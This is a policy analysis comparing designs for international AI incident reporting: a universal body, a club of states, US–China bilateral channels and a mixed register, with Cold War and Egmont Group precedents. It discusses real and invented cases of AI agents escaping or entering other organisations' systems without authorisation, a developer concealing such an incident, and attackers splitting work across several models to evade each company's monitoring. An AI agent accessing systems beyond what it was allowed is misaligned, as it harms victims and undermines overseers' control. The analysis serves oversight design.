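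The G20 is also an imperfect route to universal membership. The United States said at the start of its presidency that it would not invite South Africa to any of the year's meetings (Martí Noticias' *Estados Unidos excluye a Sudáfrica del G20 y redefine prioridades globales*). Most of the twenty countries behind the September statement have no seat of their own in the group. Burnham will also have to persuade a president who wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026).

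### A body without the United States or China

Money would not be the main obstacle to starting without the United States and China. The US government's AI testing centre has about $10 million a year, one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press, which puts the British budget at around $80 million. If an international body had a budget of that size and used the UN's current scale of dues, the United States would owe 22% of the cost and China about 20%. Without both countries, the other members' dues would have to rise by about 72%, but the total would still be small enough for a group that included Germany, Canada and Australia to afford.

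Getting evidence would be a bigger problem, though not as big as one might expect given the American refusal. American companies, rather than their government, disclosed most of the recent cases of unsafe behaviour, and they sell their models in the countries that want a body. Those countries could require any company selling an AI model there to report to the body whenever its agents enter a system in a member state. Victims and government testers could also send reports. If such a rule had applied in August, OpenAI would have known where to send its warning about Medicare and by when.

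The US government could still stop American developers from sending incident reports to the body. Until October 2026 it barred them from giving the British institute early access to their models, and it lifted the block only two days before the scientists published their letter. If it told companies to keep incident reports inside the country, they would have to break either American rules or those of their foreign customers. The body would do best to ask for facts that a victim has an obvious claim to, such as when an agent entered the victim's systems and what the agent took, because Washington would find it awkward to forbid companies from sharing them.

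Without China, the body would lack official information about Chinese developers, including those that the American security agencies accused of copying. It would still receive reports from users and victims of Chinese models in member countries. A greater danger is that two blocs would keep separate registers and distrust each other's entries. A shared reporting form and shared incident numbers would reduce that risk, and countries that belong to both blocs, like Kazakhstan, could propose them.

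Whether to start without the two largest AI powers depends on the kind of body. A register would be worth having with any membership, as long as it lists the countries and companies that do not contribute. Otherwise, readers might assume that those with no entries had no incidents. A clearing house would be useful if several frontier developers joined, whether or not their governments did. An investigator could examine the victim's side of an attack but would often need the developer's consent to go further. An inspectorate without the United States would have almost no frontier developers to inspect, and trying to create one could delay the other bodies.

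The history of the Financial Stability Board offers some hope that a small group can grow. The G7 created its predecessor in 1999, and China joined only in 2009, after the financial crisis had shown that the older membership was too narrow. But the United States had belonged from the start, so this history is a better guide to bringing in China than to persuading the United States. An AI body could accept reports from non-members from its first day, so that American and Chinese officials could try it out before deciding whether to join.

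## Bilateral exchange and the independence it preserves

On 25 September 2026, three days after rejecting global control of AI at the United Nations, President Trump agreed with President Xi Jinping at the end of a summit in Washington to set up a direct channel between their governments for AI incidents. The agreement is consistent with that rejection because a channel between two governments has no secretariat that could overrule them and no other members who could outvote them, and either side can stop using it. Bilateral exchange appeals to governments mainly because it leaves them this independence, but when one side exercises it, the other is often worse off.

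### Three freedoms and who pays for them

A party to an exchange is independent if it can decide what it shares, judge the evidence for itself, and leave.

The sender can choose to share anything from a short notification to raw logs. Under originator control, it also decides who else may see the message. A government can therefore warn a rival without revealing what an unreleased model can do or how its intelligence services learned of the incident. This leaves the recipient uncertain, especially when no message comes. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its partner had a serious incident in the past three months. If it expects the partner to report half of such incidents, hearing nothing lowers its estimate only to about 11%. If it expects the partner to report nine in ten, hearing nothing lowers it to about 2%.

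Each government also judges the evidence with its own experts and isn't bound by outside findings. French and American investigators used the same freedom when they rejected Ethiopia's explanation of the failed sensor on the 737 MAX. The disadvantage is that the sender can't control how the recipient reads its message. A government that reports an accident may find that the other side treats the report as a confession or as cover for a deliberate attack, and the two governments have no neutral party to consult. American and Chinese officials already disagree in this way about the model-copying accusations.

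The freedom to leave makes joining less risky. A White House that worries about drifting into global governance can accept a channel it can leave at any time. Its partner, however, may have hired staff and made plans assuming the information will keep coming. Even if nobody leaves, the party that needs the exchange more has a reason not to complain about a late or vague report, because the other could end the arrangement.

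### What Washington and Beijing agreed

White House and State Department officials met Chinese diplomats in Geneva in May 2024 for a first official dialogue on AI, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva dialogue did not continue after the American administration changed. When Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a new one, the world's two leading AI powers had gone about two years without a dialogue, a gap that Xiao (2026) calls remarkable in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*.

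The new dialogue began in New York in September. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it as part of their trade talks, according to China's commerce ministry. The leaders then reached their agreement at the Washington summit, and each government published its own version.

The Chinese and American accounts match closely. In China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), the two sides agree to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and to "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House fact sheet, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), schedules the next exchange "by November" and refers to "SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence". It also states that both leaders agreed to use that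 term. The Chinese account omits this agreement, and according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording. The difference in terms shouldn't matter for an urgent warning, but it would complicate any shared definition of an incident.

Neither version explains how the channel would work. By mid-November, officials had filled in only a few details in public.

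| Question | Public position by mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Which incidents call for a message? | "Serious" ones, according to Bessent, with no definition |
| Who would send it? | Bessent described each side warning the other about its own models |
| Can a victim's government use the channel to ask a question? | Not stated |
| Who staffs the channel? | Not stated; Bessent and He led the first dialogue |
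| What must companies do? | Not stated |
| What follows an alert? | Not stated |

Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) pointed out the missing triggers as soon as the White House published its fact sheet. Almost two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

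Under the arrangement Bessent described, the country whose model caused an incident sends the warning. That country has nothing to send if the developer hasn't noticed the incident, as OpenAI had not noticed the Medicare breach before August. If a hospital in Shanghai found traces of an unknown agent in its network, Chinese officials would need a way to ask Washington about it.

The companies' role is just as unclear. Unless developers have a federal duty to report incidents, the US government could join the channel and have little to share. The early-warning system that Emil Michael is building at the defence department might supply the reports, but the Treasury has led the talks with China, so a warning might have to pass from a laboratory to the defence department, then to the Treasury and then to Beijing. That route is slow for an incident in which agents take thousands of actions in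 two days.

Linking the channel to trade talks is useful because senior officials on both sides already meet often, but a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the channel. In September the two governments extended their trade truce by only two months beyond 10 November, so the truce will expire in January 2027 unless they renew it.

The day after the summit, Trump said that the United States was at least a year ahead and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to the AP report in Jamaica Gleaner's *China, US agree to establish AI safety channel* (2026). This doesn't rule out short notifications. A message that an agent has escaped, with a contact and a list of affected addresses, reveals little about how to build the model, though a fuller account of how the agent got out would reveal more.

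### The November meeting

Bessent said on 10 November that the next dialogue would cover the direct alert channel and an exchange of testing methods (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, gave the meeting's date as 27 November. It is unclear whether the meeting took place or settled any of the open questions.

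Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi spoke more generally of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control. Each government can therefore describe the understanding as it likes, and neither could easily show that the other had broken it.

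### How the channel could work

Under the proposal for a voluntary, non-punitive US–China reporting system, national AI institutes would exchange reports in confidence. A developer might report an incident to its own country's institute, whose staff would remove trade secrets and send a warning to their counterparts abroad. The counterparts would then tell the companies and agencies at risk. Institute staff can understand technical logs, and developers have less reason to fear them than prosecutors or soldiers. But the American centre is small, and China's nearest equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of existing organisations, so someone would have to decide which of them handles warnings that arrive at night.

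In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing dialogue that draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the American and Chinese armed forces have discussed safety at sea since 1998. They argue that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in attending. They also want the channel in place before a crisis. A Chinese expert quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina similarly calls a sweeping framework unrealistic and suggests talks on terminology and joint or parallel exercises on AI risks. Exercises seem especially useful because officials could test whether a message reaches the right person without revealing a real incident.

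Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster, published a more demanding list. Its post, carried by Wallstreetcn as *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, calls for China and the United States to agree on grades of risk, then on which incidents to report, how fast and with what information. It also calls for some consequence if one side fails to notify the other, and for more countries to have a say. An official close to the Chinese negotiators told Yuyuan Tantian that there had been too little time in September to work through specific issues.

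These plans conflict over whether reporting should be voluntary. Penalizing a government for not reporting would make the channel more informative, but it would also remove some of the freedom that made the channel acceptable to Washington. Neither government could fine the other, so the most likely penalty would be for one to withhold its own reports, which would leave both knowing less.

Governments would find a duty to reply easier to accept than a duty to disclose. Either government could ask the other about a suspected incident and would have to receive an acknowledgement within 24 hours, the same deadline governments must meet when the World Health Organization queries them. The reply could simply confirm that the government was looking into the matter. That government would still decide what to share, but a failure to reply would at least be easy to notice.

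Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, suggested to Yuyuan Tantian that his state could try cooperation first while the federal government moves slowly. California already receives incident reports from frontier developers, so it would have something to exchange, but it would need Congress's consent to make a binding agreement with a foreign power. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, argues that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That might prevent more incidents than any alert channel, but each government would have to accept the other's views on how it should regulate its own companies, and Trump has ruled out slowing American developers.

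### Britain loses access for a few weeks

Allies can withdraw cooperation too, so mistrust between rivals is only part of the problem. In April 2024 the British and American governments agreed to test advanced models together, and by the end of that year their institutes had jointly examined models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. In September 2026, the US government asked American companies to withhold unreleased models from the UK AI Security Institute. It reversed the request on 11 October.

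Britain couldn't have solved this with money, because the leading developers are in the United States and British testers see an unreleased model only if its developer lets them. A law on models sold in Britain might not help, since unreleased models aren't on sale there. Testing before release matters because the developer can still delay the launch if testers find that an agent tries to deceive strangers. After release, the same finding may be a report on harm that people have already suffered.

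The companies also lost some independence. A developer that wanted British testers to look for weaknesses had to weigh that against a request from its own government. Bilateral exchange can therefore protect a government's freedom to decide what to share with another state while reducing the freedom of the companies that hold the evidence.

The quick reversal suggests that the United States also valued the arrangement, or at least saw little reason to keep blocking it. But Britain could not have counted on that in September, and a smaller country with a less capable institute might have waited longer.

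A notice period would reduce this exposure while leaving both sides free to withdraw. With 90 days' notice, a request made in September would have taken effect in December at the earliest, so the October reversal would have come before British testers lost any access. Governments would want an exception for urgent security risks, and a government could misuse it. The agreement could also let each side keep the evidence it had already received and require both to finish work on any incident still under way.

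### What older exchanges between rivals achieved

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the Americans took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Nikita Khrushchev. The agreement of June 1963 created a teleprinter link rather than a telephone line. Each side wrote in its own language, which left time for careful translation, and operators sent test messages every hour. The tests showed that the line worked, but could not show whether the other government was hiding something.

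In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American naval ship, the Liberty. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the area were only going to investigate. Soviet forces might well have seen the aircraft, but they could not have known from that why the aircraft were there. A government whose AI agent had accidentally broken into a rival's network would likewise need to tell the rival quickly that it had not intended the intrusion.

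American and Soviet warships had been shadowing each other so closely that some collided. In the Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972, their navies agreed not to simulate attacks on each other's ships, to use common signals, to give three to five days' warning of exercises that endangered shipping, and to exchange information about collisions. Naval officers met every year to review incidents. A Soviet sentry's killing of an American officer in East Germany delayed the 1985 meeting, but the agreement survived. That year the American navy secretary, John Lehman, said there were far fewer incidents than in the 1960s and early 1970s. The agreement may not be the only reason, since the wider relationship between the two countries had also changed.

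In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, staffed around the clock. Under a 1988 agreement, each side notifies the other at least 24 hours before launching certain ballistic missiles. When Russia suspended the New START arms treaty in 2023, it stopped sending the notifications the treaty required but said it would continue the launch notices. Evidently, a government could end one exchange and keep another that it still found useful.

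In 2013 the United States and Russia also decided to use the centres' links for formal inquiries about cybersecurity incidents, to reduce the risk of "misperception and escalation", in the words of the statement published by The American Presidency Project. This gave a victim's government a suitable place to ask questions. The White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security* describes a working group on new threats, set up under a presidential commission as part of the same deal. The United States suspended the commission's work in 2014 after Russia seized Crimea, and the regular talks stopped. The staffed link remained, and Washington used it in October 2016 to warn Moscow about interference in the American election. Russia denied responsibility, and the link gave the two governments no way to settle the dispute.

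China's record with the United States is more mixed. In September 2015 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline for disputes over requests for help with malicious cyber activity and to meet twice a year, according to the White House text in emptywheel's *Obama and Xi Set Up a Red Cyberphone* (2015). The ministers met three times by the end of 2016. A replacement dialogue met once in 2017, and then the regular meetings lapsed. China cancelled the military maritime safety talks in August 2022 to protest US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and resumed them only in April 2024. The talks continue, with a session in Shanghai in November 2026, according to Arab News' *China, US hold annual maritime military safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

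A working line is also of little use if one side won't answer it. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Officials may refuse a call because answering it would look like a concession. Technical staff who exchange messages every week have less reason to see a single reply that way. This favours staffing the channel with AI specialists and involving ministers only in the few cases that require a political decision.

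During the Cold War exchanges, each government could check at least part of what the other told it, because both navies usually knew about a collision and satellites could detect a missile launch. But neither government can see an AI agent escape inside the other country's laboratories, so an AI channel would be more useful for explaining incidents the other side had already noticed than for uncovering ones it had missed.

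### The Egmont Group

Financial investigators have found a way to keep direct exchange between countries and still have common rules. Most countries have a financial-intelligence unit, an office to which banks report transactions that may involve money laundering or the financing of terrorism. In 1995 a number of these units began meeting as the Egmont Group, named after the palace in Brussels where they first met. It now has more than 170 members. An exchange usually goes like this:

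1. A bank reports a suspicious payment to the unit in its own country.
2. The unit's analysts find a link to another country and send a request to the unit there over the group's secure network, explaining the case and how they will use the answer.
3. The other unit searches its records and decides what it can send under its own law. It may refuse, but should explain why.
4. The first unit may use the answer only for the agreed purpose. It needs the sender's consent before passing the information to anyone else, such as a prosecutor or a third country.

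A unit can also send information without waiting for a request. The group's small secretariat does not collect case files or decide who is guilty. Senders therefore keep most of their independence, while all members use similar procedures. A new member agrees to one set of principles instead of negotiating more than 170 separate agreements, although some countries' laws still require one with each partner.

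The rules, including originator control, have some force because the group can suspend a member or cut off its access to the secure network. It suspended Nigeria's unit in 2017 over concerns about its independence and its handling of confidential information, and restored it in 2018 after a new law separated the unit from the country's anti-corruption agency. In October 2019, Vatican police raided the Vatican's own unit and seized documents. Other members worried about the information they had supplied, and the group cut the unit off from the network the next month. It restored access in January 2020, after Vatican prosecutors had agreed on how to treat the seized material.

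An AI version would need a national incident unit in every member country. Developers, victims and safety institutes would report to the unit in their own country, which could ask its counterparts abroad for information it lacked. The law could bar a unit from sharing the reports it receives with prosecutors unless the sender agreed, which would help keep learning from incidents separate from punishing people for them.

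The fit is imperfect, mainly because banks must by law report suspicious transactions, while an American incident unit would depend largely on voluntary reports. The Egmont Group's guidance also allows about a month for an ordinary answer, which is acceptable for tracing last year's payments but too slow to stop an agent that is still active. An AI network would therefore need a separate urgent line with someone always on duty. The group's light structure has not attracted everyone, either. Taiwan's unit is a member, but mainland China's has long stayed outside and relies on separate agreements with individual countries.

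### What pairs leave out

If countries share information only in pairs, third countries learn nothing unless someone decides to tell them. When OpenAI and Hugging Face compared evidence on 20 July, they solved their own problem, but neither had any duty to tell others what to look for. Similarly, the United States could warn China about an agent while Kenya remained unaware that the same agent had entered a Kenyan network. The two sides could prevent this by agreeing in advance that either may always warn possible victims, though the sender would lose a little control over the information it shares.

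The number of links also grows quickly as parties join. If every party exchanges information with every other, n parties need n(n−1)/2 links, so ten parties need 45. The 34 countries whose scientists signed the October letter would need 561 links, but only 34 if they exchanged information through a shared body.

However, the figure of 561 overstates the difficulty, because most pairs of countries would have little to tell each other about frontier models. If two of the 34 countries hosted all the important developers, 65 links would be enough: one between the two hosts, and one from each host to each of the other 32 countries. Much of the work also goes into writing the rules, and an Egmont-style network has to do that only once.

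Without common rules, reporting forms are likely to diverge, and a country with nine partners could have to fill in nine different forms about a single attack. A shared form such as the OECD's would avoid this with almost no loss of independence, since countries can agree on the fields without committing to fill them all in.

Missed patterns are a harder problem. Suppose an American company's agent causes one incident in each of six countries, and each country reports its case only to the United States. American officials then see six related cases, while each of the six governments sees only its own and may take it for bad luck. Only the American government can recognise the pattern, and it has the most reason to protect the company. The six could find the pattern themselves only if they talked to one another, but none would know which other countries to ask.

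A network could reduce this problem if each member published a count of the messages it had sent and received, sorted by type of failure, or filed short anonymous summaries with a common office. The Egmont Group already publishes selected cases for training. But a count can be misleading if two members report the same attack, and an anonymous summary may still reveal which company was involved. A government that refused to contribute could also leave a large gap in the record, and the other members would have no right to see what it had withheld.

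Independence is also worth more to some countries than to others. The United States could end an exchange with Australia and lose little information about frontier models, while Australia would lose its most direct official source on the companies whose agents had entered its systems. A network with common rules would help Australia by letting it complain to other members if the United States ignored a request. But the network's strongest penalty is suspension, and suspending the United States would cut Australia off from the partner it most needed.

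## Three incidents traced through each design

Australia would also struggle to get evidence from a large body that the United States never joined. How the designs compare depends partly on the incident. The three incidents below are invented. In all of them, state A hosts most of the frontier developers, B has one developer and a capable safety institute, and C has neither. Each incident goes through four designs:

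- A universal body to which every state belongs. Developers report to its staff in confidence, and the staff warn members and investigate where national law lets them.
- A club of willing states with common rules and a small staff. Any developer that sells in a member state must report to it. A and B belong, and C does not.
- A set of bilateral exchanges. A exchanges information with B, and B with C, but A has no arrangement with C.
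- A mixed design, in which evidence passes directly between the parties. A central office maintains a common form, a list of contacts in every country and a minimal register. Each entry gives a number, the dates, the countries affected, the type of failure, whether the agent is still active, and links to related entries.

The mixed design resembles recommendations from several sources. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which draws on a closed meeting of 36 experts in December 2025, recommends "interoperability rather than uniformity", so that national systems can connect without having identical rules. *Physical AI* (2026) likewise calls for compatible evidence and investigation procedures instead of identical legal systems.

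Assuming that A joins the universal body is generous, given the American position. In every design, a developer in A or B has one day after finding an incident to report it to its national incident unit, and to the body or club if there is one. Each office then takes a day to read a message and send it on. Getting a sender's permission to share its evidence takes three days. Real offices may be slower, but using the same delays in every design makes the designs comparable.

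### An agent enters systems in two other countries

On day 0, a developer in A reviews old test records and finds that one of its agents entered the systems of a parts supplier in B and a tax office in C three weeks earlier. The developer knows what the agent copied but not how sensitive the files are. Neither victim has noticed anything. *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports a similar real case, in which Anthropic discovered after the Hugging Face breach that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing.

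With a universal body, the staff receive a notification and the agent's network addresses on day 1. They warn B and C on day 2, and both can start searching their own records. The staff decide who else to tell, under rules that members agreed beforehand. B and C probably won't see any transcripts, because a developer reporting to a body with almost 200 members is likely to send a summary and let a few investigators read the rest on its premises.

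In the club, B also gets its warning on day 2. C gets one the same day if the rules let the staff warn outsiders, and otherwise gets none.

Under bilateral exchange, A's unit gets the report on day 1 and sends it to B's unit on day 2. The two units know each other, so A may include transcripts, under originator control. B's analysts notice the address of C's tax office on day 3 and ask A whether they may tell C. If A agrees, C gets a summary on day 6. If A refuses, B must either keep the information from C or break its agreement with A.

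In the mixed design, the developer fills in the common form once and sends it on day 1 to the contacts in A, B and C, with the network addresses attached. The central office opens a register entry on day 2. B can get the transcripts through its arrangement with A. C is entitled only to the form and the addresses, but the register entry lists B as another affected country, so C knows whom to ask.

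A developer could write directly to both victims on day 0 in any of the designs. OpenAI eventually wrote to Australia, but its email went to a generic address. Here, a contact list maintained by an international office saves C between one and five days.

Each victim can use its own records to check the developer's account of what happened on its systems, but neither can tell whether the agent also entered a third organisation's systems without the developer noticing. Someone has to read the full logs to find that out, and C has to trust whoever does. Under the universal design, the body's investigators would do this if A's law lets them in, and under the bilateral and mixed designs, B's analysts would.

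The form should help with this. Eurasia Review suggests that an incident record separate what the agent did from researchers' theories about its intentions, and state the conditions under which testing resumed. C's officials could use those conditions straight away to check whether the same agent is running again.

C might not qualify for a warning if the threshold were high. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes two specialists who expect different triggers for the channel between the US and China. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other resources in either country is a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a hospital shutdown. C's tax office would get a warning under Triolo's test but probably not under Chan's.

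Suppose A quarrels with its partners on day 5, withdraws from every arrangement and forbids the developer to send anything more. The universal body and the club still have the report and have already sent their warnings, but their investigation stops. In the mixed design, C has had the form since day 1 and the register entry remains. Under bilateral exchange, B is still waiting for A's permission, so C hears nothing. Britain experienced a similar withdrawal when it briefly lost access to unreleased American models.

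### One attack spread over three companies

In the second incident, a group linked to the government of a fourth state, D, plans to break into C's water utilities. It asks a model from company X to explain the public manual for a pump controller. It asks company Y's model to correct a network script, and company Z's model to write polite emails in C's language to suppliers. Companies X and Y are in state A, and Z is in state B. The work begins on day 0 and the attack comes on day 30.

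None of the companies has an incident to report. Schwab and colleagues found that every reporting duty in the twenty jurisdictions they studied requires one party to report on what it controls, and that no body is responsible for putting all the information together. A body designed to accept only incident reports would therefore receive nothing before day 30, regardless of who its members were. The companies would have to share signals too weak to count as incidents.

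Weak signals can be strong evidence when combined. Suppose a million innocent customers use all three companies' models, and each company's monitoring wrongly marks one in a thousand of them as slightly suspicious. Each company then has about 1,000 innocent people on its list, which is too many to investigate closely. If the errors are independent, any two lists share about one innocent customer, and the chance that any innocent customer is on all three is about one in a thousand. A customer who is on all three lists therefore deserves a close look.

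Real errors are not independent, because the same security researcher may look odd to every company. A careful group would also open each account under a different name, so the companies would have to match payment details or network addresses instead of names.

They could do this without exchanging customer lists. Software can turn a card number into a code, called a hash, that is very hard to reverse and is always the same for a given number. Because somebody could hash every possible card number to find a match, the companies would mix in a secret key that they share and the central office does not have. The office could then see that two codes match without learning whose card it is.

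*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a similar approach for organisations whose AI agents work together. They do not need to give one another full access to their systems, but they should add joint oversight to detect harm that none of them can see alone.

If the companies submitted codes every week, the office could find the match on day 7. X, Y and Z could then compare the accounts directly, and C could have a warning with indicators by about day 10, twenty days before the attack. C's officials could check the warning by looking for the emails.

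Any design with a central staff could offer this matching, but the membership affects how safely it works. D belongs to the universal body, so the staff would have to warn three companies and one other member without D finding out, and some governments would not believe they could. A club can leave D out. It would work well here because A and B both belong, but C would again depend on a rule for warning outsiders.

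Companies could also match signals among themselves. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), the three companies hope to launch their own body for safety standards, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Companies might find a match faster than governments, but they know much less about hostile groups. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes an American centre where government agencies would share profiles of attackers and alerts about current operations, and developers would share incident reports and early signs of coordinated campaigns. The paper criticises the Trump administration's plan for such a centre because it covers industries that use AI but leaves out the companies that develop frontier models.

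Bilateral exchange does worst. X and Y are in the same country and might share what they know, but that would reveal only two of the three parts. A's unit would need to ask B's about a particular account to get information from Z, as a member of the Egmont Group asks another about a particular payment, and nobody knows which account to ask about before the attack. After day 30, C has the emails and the script but nothing to show which models produced them. It can ask B to question Z, but it has no arrangement with A.

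The mixed design also fails if its register is as small as the one described above, because nobody has an incident to enter. It needs the matching service as a separate function, which would make the central office considerably more powerful.

In all four designs, a match is a reason to investigate, not proof that D was responsible. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed system for collecting evidence about groups of AI agents, warns that accusing a named party on the basis of plentiful, easily gathered evidence leads to confident mistakes. The staff should therefore send C the indicators first and consider blame only after someone has examined the accounts.

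### A developer that says nothing

In the third incident, a developer in A finds on day 0 that its agent has copied designs from an engineering company in B. Managers decide to keep quiet and delete the test environment. In one version, A's government does not know. In the other, it knows and helps them, because its armed forces use the same model.

The choice of design makes no difference while the incident stays secret, because nobody outside learns anything. On day 60, the engineering company finds unfamiliar logins in its records and tells B's unit. The company and B control this evidence, so they can give it to anyone without asking A.

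If A's government is innocent, the bilateral channel works well. B asks A on day 61, A's unit orders the developer to answer, and B may have transcripts within a week or two. The universal body and the club can ask the same question, but going through another office adds a day. In the mixed design, B also asks A directly, and the register records an open question. If a company in C has found similar logins, C can link its own case to B's.

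If A's government is helping, it replies that it knows of no incident. Under the bilateral design, B can then publish its evidence, stop sharing information with A or let the matter drop, and a country that depends on A may well let it drop. The universal body's staff can ask again, compare B's evidence with reports from other countries and tell members that A has not explained itself. They cannot enter A's laboratories, and they may hesitate to offend a government that pays much of their budget. The club can suspend A, but it would then lose A's reports. In the mixed design, the entry stays open and unexplained. This is a mild penalty, similar to the one Russia has faced since other countries traced the ruthenium cloud to the Urals.

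### What independent detection could add

All of this depends on the engineering company noticing the logins. Four sources could reveal a concealed incident, and they have different weaknesses.

Victims' records are the hardest for a developer to destroy, but they rarely show whether the intruder was an AI agent or a person. Developers could give the central office the network addresses from which they run tests. A victim could then submit a suspicious address and learn whether it matched, without seeing the whole list. This check would still miss an agent that escaped through somebody else's server.

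Government testers can find out whether a model tends to break into systems, which may make a developer's denial less believable, but they cannot show that it broke into a particular company on a particular day. The Future Society notes that giving safety institutes enforcement powers would undermine their voluntary access to unreleased models. An institute that reported its suspicions about a developer to an international body might likewise lose access to that developer's next model.

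Outside auditors need records that the developer cannot change undetected. *HANSARD* would have each organisation continuously publish a code for its logs and reveal the logs only under legal process. The software gives every log entry its own code, combines the codes in pairs to make new ones, and repeats this until one code remains. If anybody changes or deletes an entry afterwards, the logs no longer produce the published code. An auditor can confirm that an entry belongs to a log of a million entries by checking about 20 codes, without reading the others.

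Such logs could also establish when the company learned of the incident, which matters when a reporting deadline starts on the day of discovery. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) suggests that a tamper-evident timeline can help to show when an organisation detected an incident and what evidence it had at each stage.

The published code proves that nobody has altered the log since publication, but not that the agent's entries were true or that the developer recorded everything. The developer must also keep the logs, because once it deletes them the code can prove only that they existed. The EU's AI Act requires some logs to be kept for at least six months, which *HANSARD* considers short compared with how long intruders can go unnoticed. Longer storage would worsen the conflict with privacy law, though *The CYBER-BRIDGE project* (2026), which describes a European platform for sharing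 evidence across borders, notes that courts want complete and unalterable records.

Whistleblowers can provide information that logs don't contain, such as who decided to stay silent. Participants in the meeting that The Future Society summarised wanted laws stating that non-disclosure agreements cannot stop employees from reporting AI hazards to the competent authorities. But an authority in A cannot help an employee whose government is part of the concealment. A bilateral channel between governments would make matters worse by passing the employee's report back to A. A central office could accept reports from individuals, although A might prosecute the employee for revealing state secrets.

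To illustrate how the four sources combine, using invented numbers, suppose victims have a 30% chance of exposing the incident, government testers 10%, auditors 20% and whistleblowers 15%. If these chances are independent, the probability that all four miss it is 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.85, or about 43%, which leaves a 57% chance of discovery. If A's government helps, its testers say nothing, and the chances for auditors and whistleblowers might fall to 5% each. The chance of discovery is then about 37%, most of it from the victims. Both totals are above the 25% at which staying silent stopped being worthwhile in the earlier example. But a developer with its government's protection also expects a smaller penalty, so a 37% chance of discovery may not be enough to make it report the incident.

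CSET recommends an independent agency to investigate the causes of significant AI incidents. In this last case, the agency would need foreign members, or at least investigators whom A's government could not dismiss.

### The four designs compared

The table assumes that each design works as described, with A as a member where possible.

| | Universal body | Club of willing states | Bilateral exchanges | Mixed design |
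|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed in the first incident | B and C hear on day 2 | B on day 2; C on day 2 or never | B on day 2; C on day 6 or never | B and C on day 1 |
| Coverage | Every country, if the AI powers join | Members, and developers that sell there | Only countries with a link | Every country with a contact, but thinly |
| Candour | Low, because so many states belong | Fairly high in a small club | Highest between allies; low between rivals | High between allies; low in the register |
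| Protection of secrets | Depends entirely on the staff | Moderate | Strong, because the sender controls the evidence | Strong, because the office holds little evidence |
| Detection of patterns | Best, if it also accepts weak signals | Good among members | Poor | Good only with a matching service |
| Resistance to one party's withdrawal | Fair; old reports remain | Fair; old reports remain | Poor for that party's partners | Good for forms and entries; poor for evidence |
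| Use to states without frontier developers | High | High for members only | Low, unless a partner needs them | Moderate: quick warnings, few transcripts |

C would be better off under a universal body that A really joined than under the mixed design, because that body's investigators could read logs that C will never see. But the mixed design requires A to give up much less, so A is more likely to take part.

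### Where the mixed design could fail

The central office cannot check what people put in the register. If the developer in the first incident wrote that its agent had copied nothing of value, the entry would look just as reliable as an honest one. C could dispute the entry only if it had found something in its own records. The office could require a log code with every entry so that investigators could test the claim later. It could also mark entries that nobody outside the developer had confirmed.

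Somebody also has to decide what leaves each country. *Federated Forensics* (2026) describes a comparable system for police forces that train AI models together. All raw evidence stays with the local agencies, and a regional layer has a "policy gate" that separates what the region may use from what may cross the jurisdictional boundary. In the mixed design, A's incident unit would control this gate for most of the world's frontier developers. It could hold back an embarrassing entry and claim that it was secret. Letting developers file the short form directly, without waiting for the unit, would limit this, but A would have to allow that by law.

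When every incident has two routes, the developer may assume that A's unit told C, while the unit assumes that the developer did. The register should therefore record when each affected country acknowledged the warning, and the office should telephone any country that has not done so within a day. In the first incident, this would take very little effort and might matter more than any other feature of the design.

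Countries also need someone to receive incident alerts. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses countries' readiness to exchange AI risk information partly by whether their emergency response team belongs to an international network, whether they have signed a sharing arrangement that explicitly covers AI, and whether they have taken part in multinational exercises with AI scenarios. A country with none of these could be on the contact list and still miss an alert. Many countries would also have little information to contribute. Schwab and colleagues found no provision for reporting serious incidents with general-purpose AI in eight of the twenty jurisdictions they studied, including Switzerland, South Africa and Canada, whose government is promoting an international board.

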